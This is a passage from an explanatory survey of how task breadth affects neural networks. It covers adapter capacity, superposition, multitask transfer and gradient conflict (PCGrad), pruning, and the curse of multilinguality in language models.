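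He compared one adapter for all twelve emotions with *clustered* adapters, one for each group of similar emotions. To find the groups, he measured how closely the tasks matched in the direction they pushed the weights. Both setups had the same total rank. When it was 8, the shared adapter scored 0.708 and the clustered ones 0.821.

Under the inequality, it should matter which tasks share an adapter. Suppose four labels form two identical pairs, and two adapters can carry one bit each. The adapters can carry all four labels if each pair has its own adapter, but if the pairs are split up, each adapter has two independent labels, and the two together can carry only two of the four bits. In Khan's experiment, though, random groups scored 0.800 at a total rank of 8, nearly as well as groups of similar emotions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

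A further set of results, some from an earlier version of his test, casts more doubt on a shortage of room:

| Arrangement | Total rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 4 | 0.725 |
| One shared adapter, trained with PCGrad | 4 | 0.903 |
| One shared adapter | 12 | 0.738 |
| Groups of similar emotions | 12 | 0.827 |
| Random groups | 12 | 0.824 |
| One adapter per emotion | 12 | 0.830 |
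| Separate specialist for each emotion | 12 each | 0.929 |

PCGrad is a training method that reduces *gradient conflict*, which occurs when two tasks push the same weights in opposite directions at the same step. One shared adapter of rank 4, trained with PCGrad, did much better than several adapters with a total rank of 12. The small adapter therefore had room for most of what the twelve tasks needed, but ordinary training had not used that room. The specialists still did slightly better, but they had far more rank and computation in total.

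Other evidence also suggests that the shared adapter had enough room. More room should have helped if the adapter lacked it, but raising its rank from 4 to 24 in the main experiment lowered its score from 0.744 to 0.596. Twelve yes/no labels contain at most 12 bits, while four 16-bit numbers can nominally hold 64. Khan gets a lower capacity by assuming that noise blurs the numbers, and the result depends on how much noise he assumes.

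The inequality gives no reason to expect grouping to beat sharing. A single layer with the combined capacity of several smaller ones could hold all their contents side by side. An adapter inside BERT can't quite do this because its changes affect every task, but that limit comes from how adapters work rather than from the number of bits.

Khan's other experiment used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. At a total rank of 8, the average score was 0.712 with one adapter, 0.723 with grouped adapters and 0.720 with one adapter per task. He attributes the smaller gain to the tasks having less in common. But a larger gain would have been just as plausible, since unrelated tasks should compete harder for a shared adapter. The inequality is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that it explains why Khan's shared adapters did badly.

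### A model that knows its task

The inequality applies when one representation has to support every task, as in a driving system that must find the lanes, signs and pedestrians in each camera image. It usually doesn't apply to a chatbot, because the prompt specifies which task to do.

If a network is told which of the four yes/no questions about a photograph to answer, the layer needs to carry only one bit, the answer to that question, even when the labels are independent. Khan covers this case in a second version of the inequality, where both the capacity and the redundancy may depend on the task. The weights still have to store how to answer all four questions, so they are usually the tighter limit for a generalist that does one task at a time.

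The order of the inputs also matters. If the network processes the photograph before it receives the question, the layers that represent the photograph must keep the information needed to answer any likely question. Language models often face this problem when a question follows a long document, although they can spread the information over many tokens.

### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that, in small networks, a layer with r numbers can represent more than r unrelated features. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the network represents it as a direction in the space of the layer's numbers. A layer with two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. In *superposition*, the network uses directions that are not quite at right angles, so a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions.

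*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets out the model used in these experiments:

x = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The list f contains the activity level of each feature. The table W compresses f into the shorter list x, and the second line estimates f from x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a list of adjustable constants.

For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If b is 0 and only the first feature is on, the network computes 1 for that feature and −½ for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative numbers into 0, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two features are on together, each gets 1 − ½ = ½, half of what it should be. This error is called *interference*.

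Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. That should suit a generalist, since a prompt about a rental contract seldom involves chess openings, and the features for both could share dimensions with little interference. Tasks that often occur together would interfere more. However, *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

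Wider layers reduce interference between features because random directions in them are closer to perpendicular. With 1,000 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 3%. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that when a toy network represents many more features than it has dimensions, its loss is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so doubling the width halves the loss.

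Measurements on real language models come close to this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that in a set of open models, the part of the loss that depends on the width m fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, so doubling the width cut that part by about 47%. The review cautions that this agreement does not show that interference causes the loss throughout the network, because the supporting measurements covered only the last layer, where the model chooses the next token.

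Interference can affect some features more than others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes an arrangement in which the most common features are spread widely apart and overlap only slightly with any other feature. The rare ones are packed into a small range of angles, where they can overlap heavily with each other. If real networks do something similar, a shortage of dimensions would mostly harm rare tasks, just as a shortage of weights does in the knapsack example.

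## When does learning other tasks help, and when does it hurt?

At equal size, the best possible specialist does at least as well on its task as any generalist. But training may not find the best specialist's weights, and examples of other tasks can lead it to better weights than it would otherwise find. Training on other tasks as well can make a network better at a task than training on that task alone, which is called *positive transfer*, or worse, which is called *negative transfer*.

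The practice of adding tasks on purpose took shape in the 1990s. In 1994, Caruana trained networks to follow a road and to recognise objects. Networks that learned several related tasks at once did 10% to 40% better on new examples. He attributed the gain to the hidden layer that the tasks share, where gradient descent adds up the corrections from all of them. In *Multitask Learning* (1997), he demonstrated the practice in three domains and expected it to have many uses on real problems.

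To see why this can help, suppose an insurer wants to identify letters from customers who are about to cancel, but has only ten labelled letters. Its network can compute 1,000 yes/no features of a letter. One of them, whether the customer is dissatisfied, gives the right answer. The other 999 are irrelevant, but each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels. On average about one of them will match, perhaps whether the letter mentions a Tuesday, and the ten letters provide no way to distinguish it from the right feature.

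Suppose the network also learns a second task, such as deciding which letters need a reply from a manager, with ten labelled letters of its own. If this task also depends on dissatisfaction, an irrelevant feature has to match all 20 labels to fit both tasks, and the expected number of such features is about 0.001. The second task therefore adds data about dissatisfaction and rules out a solution that fitted by chance, without any new labels for cancellations. It would not help if managers replied only to large claims. It also would not help much if the network used a separate feature for each task, which Wu and colleagues showed is possible when the shared layer is wide enough.

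### Skills that build on simpler skills

When a skill depends on simpler skills, more examples of the same task may not be enough to learn it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, demonstrated this with an artificial task. Each input has 64 random bits and four switches, and each switch has its own set of four bits. When one switch is on, the network must work out whether that switch's four bits contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four switches are on, it must do this for all 16 bits together.

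Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the 16-bit task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on an equal mixture of the 16-bit task and the four small ones. Of these, 27 learned the 16-bit task, usually within 200 million examples, only a fifth of which came from that task.

The 16-bit task is hard to learn directly because a partial solution is no better than guessing. A network that counts 15 of the 16 bits correctly is right only half the time, since the missing bit is as likely to be a one as a zero. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Gradient descent doesn't try them one by one, but comparing the two counts gives a rough idea of how much harder the 16-bit task is. A network that can already do the four small tasks only has to combine their answers. For example, if three of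 the four sets contain an odd number of ones, the total is odd.

Networks with two hidden layers could do the small tasks in one layer and combine the answers in the next. They learned much faster than networks with one hidden layer, of which 19 out of 40 succeeded. But even networks with one hidden layer learned faster from the mixture than from the 16-bit task alone, so combining the answers in a later layer can't fully explain the speedup.

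Both groups of networks had the same design and could hold the same weights, so this is a clear case of a specialist failing because its training was too narrow. It does not show that unrelated tasks help, because each small task was part of the large one. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

### Cutting a general network down to one skill

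If a narrow skill needs broad training, a developer can train a general network first and then *prune* it, removing what the skill doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues estimated how much removing each neuron would change the loss on the wanted task, removed the neurons with the smallest effect and briefly retrained the rest.

They first tried this on handwritten digits. Their general network had 2,400 hidden neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. To get a small network that recognised the even digits with at least 97% accuracy, they compared pruning, training from scratch and *distillation*, where a small network learns to reproduce a larger one's output probabilities. Only pruning reliably reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

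Pruning also did best when Michaud and colleagues narrowed a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to the programming language Python. At a given size, the pruned network needed much less data to reach the same loss than one trained from scratch or distilled from a model with 8 billion parameters. They call this finding tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model. The comparison also doesn't count the original training of Llama, so it applies to a developer who already has a general model.

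Pruning may not leave a pure specialist. In the networks trained on the bit-counting tasks, removing everything that one skill didn't need often left part of another skill intact. Michaud and colleagues solved this by training the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. They did not check which other skills the pruned Llama had kept. After retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python, so the method had not found a separate set of Python neurons.

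Michaud and colleagues connect this to the open question of whether a general model's breadth comes from many separate skills or from a single method it uses for everything. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to extract one into a small network. If the model uses a single method, a small specialist may never be as good as the general model.

### Gradient conflict

Two tasks that train together can also require opposing changes to the same weights. A task's *gradient* is the list of slopes of its loss with respect to each weight. Multiplying two gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives their *dot product*. If the dot product is negative, the tasks are in *gradient conflict*, and a small gradient descent step on one task alone will lower that task's loss and raise the other's.

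For example, suppose a network has two weights, task A has the gradient (1, 0) and task B has the gradient (−0.5, 1). The dot product is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so the tasks conflict. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, the method that Khan tried on his shared adapter. It removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

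Here |g_B|² is the dot product of B's gradient with itself, which is 1.25. The formula turns A's gradient into (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), which is at right angles to B's original gradient. The same calculation turns B's gradient into (0, 1). Training then uses the sum of the two adjusted gradients, (0.8, 1.4). PCGrad doesn't change gradients that don't conflict. With more than two tasks, it goes through the pairs in random order.

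The table compares this with adding the original gradients. The last two columns give the change in each loss per unit of step size, for very small steps.

| Gradients of A and B | Method | Combined gradient | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | falls by 0.5 | falls by 0.75 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | PCGrad | (0.8, 1.4) | falls by 0.8 | falls by 1 |
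| (10, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | Plain sum | (9.5, 1) | falls by 95 | rises by 3.75 |
| (10, 0) and (−0.5, 1) | PCGrad | (8, 5) | falls by 80 | falls by 1 |

In the first example the tasks conflict, but the plain sum still improves both. In the second, A's gradient is so large that the plain sum makes B worse. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does harm only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. With sharp curvature, a step of ordinary length helps the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than their slopes suggest.

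PCGrad is closer to plain summing than it looks. In the first example, (0.8, 1.4) is 1.5 times A's gradient plus 1.4 times B's, which is almost the plain sum with a longer step. In the second, (8, 5) is 1.05 times A's gradient plus 5 times B's, so PCGrad mainly gives B more weight. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proved that PCGrad is always equivalent to reweighting the tasks at each step.

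Reweighting can't make up for a lack of capacity. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight w, task A needs w = 1 and task B needs w = 0. For any w between 0 and 1, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad reduces both to zero and the weight stops moving. Simply summing the gradients would have moved w to 0.2, where the combined loss is lowest. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that PCGrad can stop in this way, but consider it unlikely in practice because gradients calculated from small batches of examples are rarely exact opposites.

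The method has many variants. According to *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024), one drops a conflicting gradient at random, and another also adjusts gradients that already agree. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) proposes a third. It also points out that PCGrad needs the random order to work well, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

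### Is plain summing good enough?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad. They divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, into 20 tasks with 2,500 training pictures each. A single network trained with PCGrad classified 71% of new pictures correctly, compared with 67.7% for separate networks trained on one task each. In a second test, one network trained with PCGrad learned all ten simulated robot tasks, such as pressing a button, while one trained with plain summing learned fewer than half. Separate networks also learned all ten, but needed about 2 million more steps of practice.

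Kurin and colleagues repeated the robot test and added three collections of pictures. They gave plain summing the usual protections against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, and changed how rewards were scaled in the robot tasks. None of the special methods then did consistently better than plain summing. PCGrad also took about 35 times as long to train as plain summing on a collection of faces with 40 yes/no tasks. On a set of 50 robot tasks, plain summing took about 15 hours and PCGrad took more than a week.

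The face experiment also shows that the difficulty was overfitting. Without the protections, simply summing the task losses quickly brought the training loss of all 40 tasks close to its minimum, so neither gradient conflict nor a lack of capacity had kept the network from learning its training examples. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods had helped mainly by reducing overfitting.

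Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results formed a curve along which French translation could improve only if Chinese translation got worse. PCGrad and four other multi-task optimization methods produced models on the same curve, so a developer could get the same results by choosing the right mix of French and Chinese examples.

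Xin and colleagues also found a likely reason for the earlier successes. Results varied six to seven times as much across just three widely spaced learning rates as they did across different random starting weights. A new method can therefore seem better simply because its developers tested the old one at a poor learning rate.

Khan's experiment seems to contradict these studies, since PCGrad greatly improved his shared adapter. But the adapter he trained without PCGrad got worse when he enlarged it, so poor training settings may account for part of the difference. Kurin and colleagues do not rule out that simply summing the task losses falls short in some cases, and Khan may have found one.

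### Does a larger network cure negative transfer?

The translation experiment suggests that increasing a model's size helps more than special training methods do. The special methods slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. Xin and colleagues got a similar speed by using plain training on a larger model, with 187 million parameters instead of 120 million, and this improved results across the whole trade-off between French and Chinese. Improving one language still made the other worse, but a developer could get better translations into both than with the smaller model.

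Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021) studied network size more directly in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*. They trained networks of four sizes, from 29,000 to 1.85 million parameters, on one image collection or on two together. The three collections they used each had 100 categories and the same number of images.

Their measure counts gains and losses separately. Suppose a specialist gets 60 out of 100 pictures right. A network trained on two collections gets 54 of those 60 right, and also 12 of the 40 that the specialist got wrong. It has lost 6 of 60, an *interference* of 10%, and gained 12 of 40, a *transfer* of 30%. The total rises from 60 to 66, so comparing only totals would miss the six pictures it lost.

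As the networks grew, interference fell and transfer rose. The smallest networks did worse with a second collection than without it, while most of the largest did better. Interference never reached zero, but that is weak evidence that the collections keep competing, because two specialists with different random starting weights also disagree about some pictures. This measure would count those disagreements as interference and transfer.

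Li, Ju and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about size in *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*. In each task, a neural network was given some members of a community in an online network such as YouTube and had to identify the others. They chose two communities that had shown negative transfer and trained networks of increasing width on the first alone or on both. The table gives the F1 score for the first community, which is high only if the network finds most of the members and includes few outsiders.

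| Width | Trained alone | Trained with the second community | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 46.3 | 24.8 | −21.5 |
| 64 | 46.3 | 25.5 | −20.8 |
| 128 | 47.0 | 28.8 | −18.2 |
| 256 | 43.3 | 32.4 | −10.9 |
| 512 | 42.9 | 27.7 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 | 43.3 | 26.5 | −16.8 |
| 2,048 | 43.6 | 19.7 | −23.9 |

Widening the network to 256 halved the damage, but beyond that the damage grew again, and at 2,048 it was worse than at the smallest width. A lack of capacity can hardly explain this, because the specialist already scored 46.3 at a width of 32, and a network of width 2,048 can hold many networks of that size side by side. So good weights for both tasks almost certainly existed, but training didn't find them.

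Li and colleagues think the cause is the structure of the social network. A graph neural network passes information along the links between people, and the useful links differ between communities. When they sorted 100 YouTube communities into 20 groups that trained well together, patterns of links were much more similar within groups than between them. Using a separate model for each group, instead of one for all 100 communities, raised the average score from 43.4 to 49.6.

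The two studies can both be right. Zhang and colleagues averaged over every pairing of three image collections, and photographs share edges, textures and shapes. Li and colleagues picked a pair of tasks known to be harmful, so their result shows that extra width can fail but not how often it does. Their networks also learned from only a tenth of each community's members, so the wider ones may have overfitted. Extra width removes interference caused by a lack of capacity, but it adds no examples and doesn't prevent training from settling on features that suit only the other task. Both studies used networks that are tiny by today's standards, so their results may not hold for models with billions of parameters.

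### Task data, similarity and spare room

Learning other tasks helps most when the task of interest has little data. Grangier and colleagues found that earlier training on web text helped their networks far more when they had a million tokens of domain text than when they had 64 million. Xin and colleagues saw the effect of scarce data when they paired French, with 41 million training examples, with Romanian, which had about 610,000. On new sentences, the trade-off between the languages disappeared, and a single mixture gave the best results for both. Plentiful data usually favours the specialist, but the 16-bit task is an exception, because training on 2 billion examples of it did not make up for missing the simpler skills.

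Similarity between tasks also helps, but it is easy to misjudge. Zhang and colleagues compared how specialists for each collection represented the same pictures. Collections with more similar representations usually produced more transfer when the network learned them together, though not always less interference. The YouTube tasks all involved the same kind of question about the same people, but some still harmed each other. The effects of combining tasks are even harder to predict. Li and colleagues took tasks that each helped a target task on their own, and found that adding more than two of them made performance on the target worse.

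Spare capacity favours generalist networks, which need more of it as the number of tasks grows. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, networks trained on all three image datasets kept improving up to the largest size tested, while those trained on two had begun to level off. A specialist has the advantage when the network is small and there is plenty of data for its one task.

A developer can test a pair of collections before training a network on both. Zhang and colleagues did this by training networks on one collection and then fine-tuning them on the other, which takes less time than joint training. The transfer they measured this way correlated almost perfectly with the transfer from joint training, at 0.98 or higher for every network size. It correlated less well with the overall change in accuracy from joint training, at 0.74 in the largest networks and close to zero in the smallest.

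## How large is the cost of breadth in language models?

Languages are a convenient way to measure how much breadth reduces a model's performance. Each language has its own text and its own loss, so researchers can add languages to a network of fixed size and measure how its performance changes on the ones it already had. They call the expected drop the *curse of multilinguality*, a term Alexis Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. That paper presented XLM-R, a model trained on about 100 languages.

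According to Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, the original finding was that adding languages to a model of fixed size at first improves performance, especially in languages with little text of their own. Beyond some number of languages, performance drops, both within each language and when the model has to transfer a skill from one language to another. Much of the early evidence came from small models. A 2024 study by Chang and colleagues covered 250 languages but used models with at most 45 million parameters.

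In October 2025, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) reported a far larger set of measurements, from 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The experiments used text from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages, and measured the loss in 48 of those languages.

### Two languages in one network

To find out how one language affects another, Longpre and colleagues compared specialists with bilingual networks of the same size, 2 billion parameters. Take Portuguese and Spanish. The specialist trains on 42 billion tokens of Portuguese and reaches a certain loss. The bilingual network trains on an equal mixture of Portuguese and Spanish until it reaches the same loss in Portuguese. The transfer score is

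score = (2d − b) / d

where d is the specialist's 42 billion tokens and b is the number of tokens, in both languages together, that the bilingual network needed. If b is 84 billion, the network needed exactly as much Portuguese as the specialist, so Spanish neither helped nor harmed and the score is 0. A score of 0.5 would mean that 63 billion tokens were enough, only 31.5 billion of them Portuguese.

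On average, the second language did some harm. Pairs that share a script, such as the Latin alphabet, averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. By the formula, the bilingual network needed about 12% more text in the target language than the specialist when the scripts matched, and about 20% more when they differed.

Some pairs did much better than that. Transfer was clearly positive among Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, between Swedish and Norwegian, and between Indonesian and Malay. English was one of the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Urdu and Pashto, which have little text, scored badly with every partner. How much one language helped another barely predicted how much the second helped the first (the correlation across all pairs was −0.11), although close relatives such as French and Spanish affected each other about equally.

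Longpre and colleagues measured these scores directly only for pairs drawn from ten languages. To fill in the rest of a table of 38 by 38 languages, they fine-tuned a multilingual model on each language in turn, recorded how its loss in the others changed, and used those changes to predict the transfer scores. The predictions accounted for about 85% of the variation in the scores of measured pairs.

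Larger networks gained slightly more from helpful language pairs and lost much less from harmful ones, such as English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues had found the same trend with image collections.

One can also put a rough price on foreign text. Longpre and colleagues do this by adding up a language's *effective* text:

D_eff = D_t + Σ τ_i D_i + τ_other D_other

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, and D_i is the number in another language i. The weight τ_i measures how much one token of language i helps, as a fraction of what a target-language token does. The last term covers all remaining languages together. If the target were Portuguese and τ for Spanish were 0.2, 10 billion Spanish tokens would help as much as 2 billion Portuguese tokens. The full formula also gives less weight to text the model has already seen.

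A formula for predicting a multilingual model's loss in one language clearly needs to account for training text in other languages. When Longpre and colleagues left that text out, their formula predicted the loss of the largest multilingual models less accurately than guessing the average every time. When they included it, the formula accounted for 89% of the variation.

Part of the efficiency lost to breadth comes from sharing a vocabulary, even when a model trains on only one language. Longpre and colleagues trained some one-language models with a vocabulary of 64,000 text fragments built for all the languages. These models used their training compute less efficiently than models with a vocabulary built for their one language. Going multilingual hurt English most, presumably because it gains the least from other languages and loses many of its fragments to them.

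### A formula for adding languages

To measure the curse itself, Longpre and colleagues trained models of eleven sizes on twelve mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for each language. They fitted the results with

L = L_∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D_t^β

The symbols mean the following:

- L is the loss in the target language.
- L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because no model can predict text perfectly.
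- K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D_t the number of training tokens in the target language.
- A and B are constants that set the size of the two middle and last terms.
- α and β are constants that determine how fast the loss falls as the model grows or gets more text.
- φ shows how the need for parameters grows with the number of languages. Its fitted value is 0.11.
- ψ shows how the need for text in each language changes as others join. Its fitted value is −0.04, and the minus sign means that other languages replace a little of the target language's own text.

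The term with N is the extra loss from limited capacity, and the term with D_t is the extra loss from limited text. With four times as many languages and the same number of parameters, the capacity term is multiplied by 4^0.11, an increase of about 16%. If the amount of text per language stays the same, the text term shrinks by about 5%, since 4^−0.04 is about 0.95.

But 16% of one term is much less than 16% of the loss. Other results from the same fit imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, of which 1.6 is unavoidable, 0.1 comes from limited capacity and 0.3 from limited text. The last two numbers are invented, but a ratio of about one to three between them gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute.

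| | Capacity term | Text term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding languages | 0.100 | 0.300 | 2.000 |
| Four times the languages, same total text | 0.116 | 0.348 | 2.064 |
| Four times the languages, same text for each | 0.116 | 0.284 | 2.000 |

If the total amount of text stays the same when languages are added, each language gets only a quarter of the text it had before, and that reduction causes three quarters of the drop in performance. If each language keeps all its text, the gain from training on the other languages almost exactly offsets the loss from sharing the model's capacity.

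The cancellation depends on the starting balance between capacity and text. Many small commercial models were trained on far more text than this balance requires. If capacity accounted for 0.3 of the loss and text for 0.1, four times as many languages would raise the loss to about 2.04, even if all the text were kept. Breadth therefore raises the loss more in a model that is already close to its capacity, as Marek and colleagues found when they taught Spanish to small English models.

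Enlarging the model reduces the penalty for breadth. If α is 0.45, using ten times as many parameters cuts the capacity term by nearly two thirds, and the 16% applies to this smaller term. Longpre and colleagues found that adding parameters reduced the penalty more than adding text did.

### One model for four languages, or four models?

The formula also gives the increase in parameters and text needed to keep the loss constant in every language. If the number of languages K grows by a factor of r, the approach that takes the least compute is to multiply the parameters by r^(φ/α) and the total text by r^(1+ψ/β). For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues get 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so it grows by 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8 times. Each language has 32% less text than before, but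 training on the other languages makes up for the loss of text.

A developer could train four separate models instead. The table compares the options, with a single-language model set to 1. The rows for fifty languages apply the same formula to the largest mixture that Longpre and colleagues tested.

| | Parameters to store | Total text | Training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
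| Four separate models | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One model for four languages | 1.4 | 2.74 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Fifty separate models | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| One model for fifty languages | 2.6 | 17 | 44 | 2.6 |

Training one joint model takes about as much compute as training a separate model for each language. The joint model needs far less storage, and it needs less text in each language, which matters a great deal for languages with little text available. But it uses all its parameters for every answer, so an answer takes 1.4 times as much compute as one from a separate model when there are four languages, and 2.6 times as much when there are fifty. A mixture of experts can reduce this extra compute, which matters most to developers whose models will answer many questions.

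These figures come from a fitted curve that accounts for at least 87% of the variation. The curve assumes that each language has an equal share of the training text and ignores repeated text, though many languages have too little text to fill an equal share without repetition. It also predicts average loss, not particular skills.

### Fine-tune a multilingual model or start from scratch?

Someone who wants a model for one language can fine-tune an existing multilingual model or train a new one. Longpre and colleagues compared these options for eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. Their multilingual model had trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages, with 5% of them in English and 1.4% in each of the other major languages. They continued its training on one language alone and compared it with a new model that had trained on the same number of tokens in that language.

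The fine-tuned model was better at first in every language plotted, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

Grangier and colleagues observed only the first part of this pattern. Their web-trained networks still had a clear lead with 64 million tokens of domain text, and the earliest crossover here comes at more than 2,000 times that amount.

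Longpre and colleagues have no clear hypothesis about why the early advantage of starting from a multilingual model turns into a disadvantage. Perhaps the long multilingual training left the network with less capacity to learn from new text, but the comparison does not test this. The result also depends on the multilingual model, and one trained on a different mixture of languages or for less time might have a different crossover point.

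The comparison excludes the trillion tokens used to train the multilingual model. That is between three and seven times as many tokens as a new model needs to reach the crossover, so a developer who had to train the multilingual model first would need to use it for several languages to make the training worthwhile.

Most languages have too little text to reach even the lowest crossover without repetition. MADLAD-400 contains 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 705 billion of Russian and 363 billion of French, but only 125 billion of Chinese, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. A Hindi model would need to train on all of its text 18 times to reach that crossover, and a Swahili model nearly 190 times. A model learns less from each pass over the same text, so fine-tuning is likely to remain the better choice for these languages.

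### Did each language keep its text?

Studies disagree about how bad the curse of multilinguality is, and about whether it exists at all. Much of the disagreement arises because they kept different things fixed. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* by training small networks on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. They either kept the total amount of text fixed or increased it with the number of languages, and gave the languages either equal or realistic shares. They then averaged the results over all the languages or over the same ten each time.

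They tested whether a network placed texts with similar meanings close together, both within a language and across translations. In four of the eight set-ups, every measure got worse as languages were added. In the other four, at least one measure held steady or improved, and these were generally the set-ups where the tested languages still had plenty of text. For instance, when ten languages with plenty of text kept all of it, their results stayed roughly the same however many others were added. An average over all languages is also harder to interpret, since it can fall merely because the added languages have less text.

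Foroutan and colleagues found much the same in models with 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion tokens divided among 25 to 400 other languages. When those languages had their natural shares of web text, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. The loss in the other large languages also stayed stable.

This is consistent with the formula in *ATLAS*. Going from 25 to 400 languages should raise the capacity term by 36%, but only if all the languages have equal shares of the training data. Foroutan and colleagues added languages from largest to smallest, so the last few hundred were the rarest. These made up little of the training data, and a model barely learns a language that accounts for only one token in a hundred thousand.

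When Foroutan and colleagues gave rare languages more than their natural share of the training text, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. The increase was smaller when they kept all the text for the languages already in the mix, so part of it came from cutting that text. They attribute the rest largely to the poor quality of web text in rare languages.

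Their clearest comparison used models with 1.1 billion parameters and 30 languages. When the training data was fixed at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages began to decline once English made up more than about 40% of it. When the researchers kept 90 billion tokens for the other languages and added English to that, English could reach 60% of the total with hardly any effect on the rest. The amount of text in the other languages therefore mattered much more than English's share.

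The order in which the models learned the languages made no lasting difference. Some models began with English alone, or with English and three other large languages, and learned the rest later. Each time new languages joined, the loss in the earlier ones jumped and then fell. This looks like mild overwriting, which continued training on the earlier languages repaired. By the end, all the models had similar losses in languages other than English, and those that did better in English had seen more English text.

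### When keeping the text is not enough

Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, found a curse of multilinguality even though adding languages did not reduce the training text for each one. Their models process text as an image divided into small patches instead of as tokens. Each language had the same number of patches, and the researchers enlarged the training batches so that each patch came up equally often in models with 4, 8 or 16 languages.

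The table gives F1 scores for sorting sentences by topic in the four languages that all the models had learned.

| Language | 4 languages, 86 million parameters | 16 languages, 86 million parameters | 16 languages, 307 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| Hindi | 84.0 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Ukrainian | 83.8 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| Chinese | 82.9 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| Average | 84.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 |

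Adding twelve languages lowered scores on the original four by an average of 3.3 points, and using the larger model reversed the entire drop. The average changed in the same way on four other tests. Since the original languages had no less text or training than before, limited model capacity is the most natural explanation.

Kesen and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Their larger model matched the performance of a smaller one trained on fewer languages. However, they did not train a 307-million-parameter model on just four languages, which might have scored higher still, so the experiment cannot show whether training on more languages still lowers performance at the larger size.

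A model trained on English alone beat the small 16-language model on a set of English tests by 78.7 to 73.3. However, it was trained on four times as much English, so this gap combines the effects of breadth and data. The large 16-language model scored 79.6 with a quarter as much English as the English-only model.

In these pixel models, adding four languages in the Latin alphabet reduced performance on the original languages about as much as adding four in new scripts. Longpre and colleagues, however, found that a shared script helped considerably. One possible reason is that their models had a vocabulary of text fragments, which languages with the same alphabet can share, while pixel models have no such vocabulary.

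The steepest decline comes from a tiny network. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a model with 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard words. Most words in these collections are already standard, so a program that copies everything gets most of them right. The score corrects for this:

score = (accuracy − accuracy of copying) / (1 − accuracy of copying)

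If 8 words in 100 need changing, copying is 92% accurate. A model with 96% accuracy removes half of the errors and scores 0.5.

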